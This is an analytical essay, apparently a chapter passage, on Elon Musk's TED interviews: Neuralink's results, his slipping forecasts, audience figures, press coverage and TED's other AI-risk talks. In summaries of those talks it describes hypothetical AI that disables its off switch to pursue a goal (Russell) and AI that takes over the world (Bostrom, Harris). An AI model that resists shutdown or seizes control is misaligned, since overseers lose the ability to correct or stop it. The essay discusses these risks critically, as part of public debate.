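Neuralink's medical results are good. On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive its implant, according to Vance's *The Merge*. An accident in 2016 had paralyzed him from the neck down, and he had been tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. A surgeon removed a small disc of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. He can now move a cursor and play chess by thinking. In Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*, Arbaugh credits the company with helping him find work.

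In November 2026, Neuralink said it had had more than 30 participants so far, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink is also running a trial on restoring speech and planning one on vision. In the speech trial, the implant has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill, Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

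Musk told Anderson that Neuralink would do a lot of good for people with brain and spinal injuries even if it failed in its larger aim, and for Arbaugh it already has. Zheng and Meister give data rates for two experimental implants from other researchers. One turned intended handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. The other decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or roughly 5 bits per second, about half the speed of Zheng and Meister's typist. These rates can transform the life of someone who cannot speak or type, but they give no one else a reason to have surgery. Although later implants will surely do better than these early ones, they would have to be much faster than healthy hands and voices to support Musk's argument.

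Musk's forecasts for reaching that point have slipped:

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, to Urban | Implants usable by people with no disability in 8 to 10 years | 2025 to 2027 |
| 2018, to Axios | Symbiosis with AI in "on the order of a decade" | About 2028 |
| 2022, to Anderson | First human implant that year, if all went well, then at least a decade of medical uses | 2032 or later |

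The first implant came about a year after the end of 2022, a small delay by the standards of his self-driving forecasts. The medical decade lasts until at least 2034 if it is counted from Arbaugh's operation. Implants do badly on the test of progress that Musk proposed in 2015, because his predicted date for healthy people using them slipped by at least five years between 2017 and 2022.

He now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence sooner than that, around 2031, according to the forecast he gave The Economist. His AI forecasts have often slipped too. But while Neuralink went from one recipient to just over 30, AI advanced so quickly that the heads of several leading laboratories backed a slowdown.

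Musk told Fridman that people need the interface before the singularity, "or at least not long after it". The singularity here means the point at which superintelligence arrives and the future becomes very hard to predict. By his own dates, superintelligence would come first, while Neuralink was still treating patients. His plan also depends on a large share of humanity having an implant, and at a million operations a year, it would take a thousand years to reach a billion people.

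## How far the interviews spread his warnings, and TED's other talks on AI risk

Anderson's interviews with Musk are among TED's most popular videos, but far more people have watched them than have heard Musk warn about AI in them.

| Interview | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8.4 million (TED's site only) | April 2024 |
| TED2017 | 26.0 million (YouTube) | April 2024 |
| Live TED2022 | 12.3 million (YouTube) | Between January 2023 and April 2024 |
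| Factory | 10.3 million (YouTube) | May 2025 |

These figures come from saved copies of TED's page for the 2013 interview and the YouTube pages for the TED2017 and factory interviews. The count for the live interview comes from an undated table of Musk videos on Hugging Face, a site where people share data for machine learning. The Speaker Lab's *The 10 Most Popular TED Talks You Need to Watch*, updated in May 2026, still gives 26 million for TED2017, though that figure may be old.

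These are very large audiences by TED's standards. vidIQ's *TED YouTube Stats* lists 3.27 billion views across the channel's 5,876 videos on 1 November 2026, an average of about 556,000 each. The factory interview has had nearly 19 times that average, and the TED2017 interview about 47 times. People also kept watching the factory interview long after it was news. It had 9.2 million views in April 2024 and gained another 1.2 million over roughly the next year.

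### How much of the audience heard a warning

The only mention of dangerous AI in the 41-minute TED2017 interview is one sentence by Anderson near the end. The interview's 26 million views are therefore almost no evidence of how far Musk's warnings spread.

The factory interview contains more discussion of AI danger. The relevant chapters of TED's video are "Avoiding an AI dystopia", which lasts 3 minutes 25 seconds, and the one on Neuralink, which lasts 8 minutes 35 seconds. Together they make up 12 minutes of a 66-minute video, or 18 percent. But Musk and Anderson spent much of that time on household robots and on treating brain injuries. Counting half of it as discussion of AI danger, which is generous, gives six minutes, or 9 percent. The first of these chapters begins 23 minutes in, and YouTube counts a view long before then, so many of the 10 million views presumably ended before reaching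 it.

Musk has warned larger audiences elsewhere. On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI, and it had been futile. The Hugging Face table lists 67 million views for that episode, nearly eight times as many as the factory interview had at the time. A 2017 panel on superintelligence at the Future of Life Institute that included Musk had only 631,000. People who know that Musk worries about AI are therefore much more likely to have learned it from Rogan's podcast, or from headlines about the "demon", than from TED.

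Viewers' written responses to the interviews suggest the same, although the sample is tiny. The saved copy of the TED2017 page includes 20 comments, several of them spam about trading. Four repeat Musk's line about not trying to be anyone's savior, and none mentions dangerous AI. *Elon Musk and Hope for the Anthropocene*, a post on a University of Washington course blog, describes Musk's outlook as inspiring because "it is so easy to fall into the trap of hopelessness".

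### What the press reported

Trautwein's 2017 story about the tunnels mentioned AI only in a list with reusable rockets and very fast trains, as part of the future Musk was aiming for.

In April 2022 the live interview got most of the attention. Vanian's first story for Fortune, on the afternoon of the interview, was about free speech on Twitter. A second that evening, *Elon Musk’s wild interview today had him raging* (Vanian, 2022), covered Musk's anger at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Tesla's production troubles, his unhappy childhood and Twitter's algorithm. Axios' *Elon Musk opens up on how Asperger's has impacted his life* covered his childhood and Asperger's syndrome. Musk hardly mentioned AI danger in the live conversation, so these reporters had little to report about it. The full factory interview came out on Easter Sunday, when the bid for Twitter was still the main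 story about Musk.

Some outlets did report the AI remarks. Quartz mentioned the "dystopian" possibility, the stop chip and the idea of coupling human will to digital intelligence, but it presented them as a story about household robots. It also attached one quotation to the wrong question. Musk said "It's a risk, I agree" in answer to Anderson's objection to coupling, but Quartz reported it as an admission of the risk of "having fleets of Tesla bots running our homes". The article described the brain chip as Tesla's and did not mention superintelligence, so a reader would have thought Musk was worried about household robots misbehaving.

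The fullest account was *A Future Worth Getting Excited About*, an article on CleanTechnica, a website about clean energy and electric cars. It reported that Musk was much less optimistic about AI than about renewable energy, that he wanted more regulation of AI, and that he saw Neuralink as a way to keep superintelligences from dominating humanity. Many of the site's readers already followed Musk closely, so the article probably brought his warning to few new people.

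Other outlets focused on Musk's most surprising or most practical claims. Tesla North emphasized the Optimus robot and cheap, plentiful goods. Musk's remark that Neuralink might treat morbid obesity was covered separately. Science Times (2022) repeated a Business Insider report in which Andrew Jackson, who works on neural interfaces at Newcastle University, said the obesity claim was no more impossible than other claims for neurotechnology. A claim about obesity is easier to put in a headline than Neuralink's larger purpose, and easier to check with an expert.

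In 2024 the financial website Barchart quoted Musk's warning about a superintelligence that "decouples from a collective human will". Most reporters had passed over the sentence in 2022, but it fitted the news after ChatGPT appeared. A video that stays online can spread a warning years later in this way, although one article is weak evidence that this warning spread far.

### Whether the warnings changed public opinion

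Surveys show little sign that the TED interviews changed what people think about AI. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in November 2021 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37 percent said they were more concerned than excited. In December 2022, eight months after the factory interview, 38 percent said so. By the summer of 2023, the figure had risen to 52 percent.

The jump came after the release of ChatGPT and months of news that included the pause letter Musk had signed. He may have contributed to it, but so did many other people and the experience of using ChatGPT. Pew also asked about daily life, not extinction, so its question could miss a change in how seriously people take the largest risks. To isolate the effect of TED, a researcher would have to show the interview to a randomly chosen group, show others something else, and compare their answers afterwards.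 No published experiment appears to have done this.

Musk's influence is easier to trace where he spent money. He helped found OpenAI, and in 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He did both before Anderson first asked him about AI on a TED stage.

Even a popular talk devoted entirely to a warning may change little. In 2015 Bill Gates told a TED audience that the world was not ready for a pandemic, but governments were still badly unprepared when COVID-19 arrived five years later. The Speaker Lab reports 37 million views for the talk, though many of them probably came after the pandemic began, when people looked up his warning.

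### TED's talks on AI risk

TED has given AI risk a good deal of time, mostly through speakers other than Musk. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued that nobody should count on keeping a superintelligence locked up, so its makers must work out in advance how to give it human values. His example was an AI told to make people smile, which takes over the world and puts electrodes in their faces.

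The writer Sam Harris followed in 2016 with *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris argued that if intelligence is information processing, and people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build a machine far more intelligent than themselves. That machine might treat people as people treat ants, without hatred but with little concern. Harris also discussed joining AI to the brain, six years before Musk proposed it to Anderson. He said that people usually want a technology's safety problems solved before they put it inside their heads, and that a superintelligence on its own is probably easier to build than one that merges smoothly with a human mind. The second point is a serious problem for Neuralink, because companies in a race will tend to build the easier thing first.

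Stuart Russell gave *3 principles for creating safer AI* at TED2017, in the same week as Musk's interview. He pointed out that a robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that it may be doing something wrong. Musk's stop chip deals with the same problem in hardware. Russell's proposal goes deeper because it would remove the machine's reason to resist, but nobody has yet shown how to build it reliably into a very capable system.

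In 2018 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He argued that learning from mistakes worked well enough for fire and cars but would be a terrible strategy for AGI, where one mistake could be too many. Musk had made the same argument to the governors a year earlier.

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the alignment problem for more than two decades, gave the bleakest of these talks, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* He expected that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. He said he had no realistic plan, and the best he could suggest was an international ban on large training runs, with extreme measures to enforce it.

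At TED2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript of Anderson's interview with Altman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that the greatest danger comes from agents, AI systems that people allow to pursue projects on their own. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, argued that the heads of the AI companies all believe the race is inevitable, and that this shared belief creates much of the risk.

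The talks by Bostrom and Sam Harris have each had millions of views, far fewer than the 26 million of Musk's TED2017 interview, but they are almost entirely about AI risk. Someone who wants to understand the danger would learn more from either talk than from all four of Musk's interviews.

### How Anderson questioned Altman

Anderson treated AI danger very differently when he interviewed Altman on 11 April 2025. Judging by the length of The Singju Post's transcript, they spent well over half the conversation on safety, agents, regulation and Altman's power. Anderson asked for the scariest thing Altman had seen inside OpenAI, and how many people had left its safety team. Altman did not know the exact number and pointed to the company's safety record. Anderson replied that a record "isn't the issue", because the systems were growing exponentially more powerful. He said what mattered was whether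 OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger.

Anderson challenged Altman on other subjects too. When Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers would give 14 definitions of AGI, Anderson called that worrying for a company whose mission was to build it safely. When Altman said people could choose not to use agents, Anderson answered that someone might still send one onto the internet with a harmful instruction. He also asked whether Altman would press a button that gave his son a wonderful life but carried a 10 percent chance of destroying him. Altman said no, and denied that his work was like that.

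Anderson's interview with Altman differs most from the factory interview in its questions about regulation. Musk and Altman had both called for a government agency to oversee AI. Anderson put the subject off with Musk, but he asked Altman whether he still believed in the licensing agency he had proposed to the US Senate. Altman said he no longer thought it was "quite the right policy proposal" and now favored outside safety testing under a framework that the companies might design themselves. A similar question to Musk could have established what he wanted his regulator to do.

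Anderson also let up on Altman at times. He showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings* and cited Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman. When Altman challenged him to name an example, Anderson mentioned OpenAI's move toward becoming a for-profit company, but softened this by saying he did not think money was Altman's motive. He ended by telling Altman that everyone there would be "cheering you on to do the right thing".

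Deference toward Musk may explain some of the difference, but the two men were also in different positions. In 2022 Musk had left OpenAI and had no AI laboratory of his own, whereas Altman in 2025 ran a company with 500 million weekly users. Anderson had also been gentler with Altman when fewer people were worried about AI. TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021) opened a podcast season in which guests made "a case for" optimism, though the episode also covered whether AI might destroy humanity. By contrast, TED's radio program rebroadcast the 2025 interview under the title *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*.

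When Altman remarked that Anderson was evidently "not a big AI fan", Anderson disagreed, saying that he used it every day and would not want to live at any other time. He thought people should hold "a passionate belief in the possibility" without being seduced by it, because "things could go horribly wrong". He also remarked that the charge of being corrupted by power could apply to Musk as well, though he had said nothing that sharp to Musk about AI.

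### Whether the Musk interviews were too soft

Even CleanTechnica, in an article friendly to Musk, called the factory interview "a bit of a softball interview", though it added that Anderson was less easygoing about AI. But the hard questions it described were about Musk's missed forecasts for self-driving cars, and Anderson did press him on those. On the danger of AI, Anderson made one good objection, to the idea of coupling, and then dropped the subject.

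There is a reasonable case for Anderson's friendly style. He opened the TED2017 interview by saying that he wanted to explore Musk's vision of an exciting future, according to Bronner's transcript, and it is hard for a guest to explain a vision while answering objections to every part of it. Musk himself argued for hope in the live interview, saying that the future "cannot be about one miserable thing after another" because people need something that makes them want to live, according to CleanTechnica. Friendly questions can also draw out more than hostile ones. Musk gave his clearest statement about superintelligence because Anderson simply asked what worried him most.

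The defense is stronger for rockets and batteries than for AI. Musk's hopeful future depended on a regulator and on a way to keep superintelligence tied to human wishes, and he raised both himself. Anderson would not have interrupted the vision by asking how either would work, since both were part of it.
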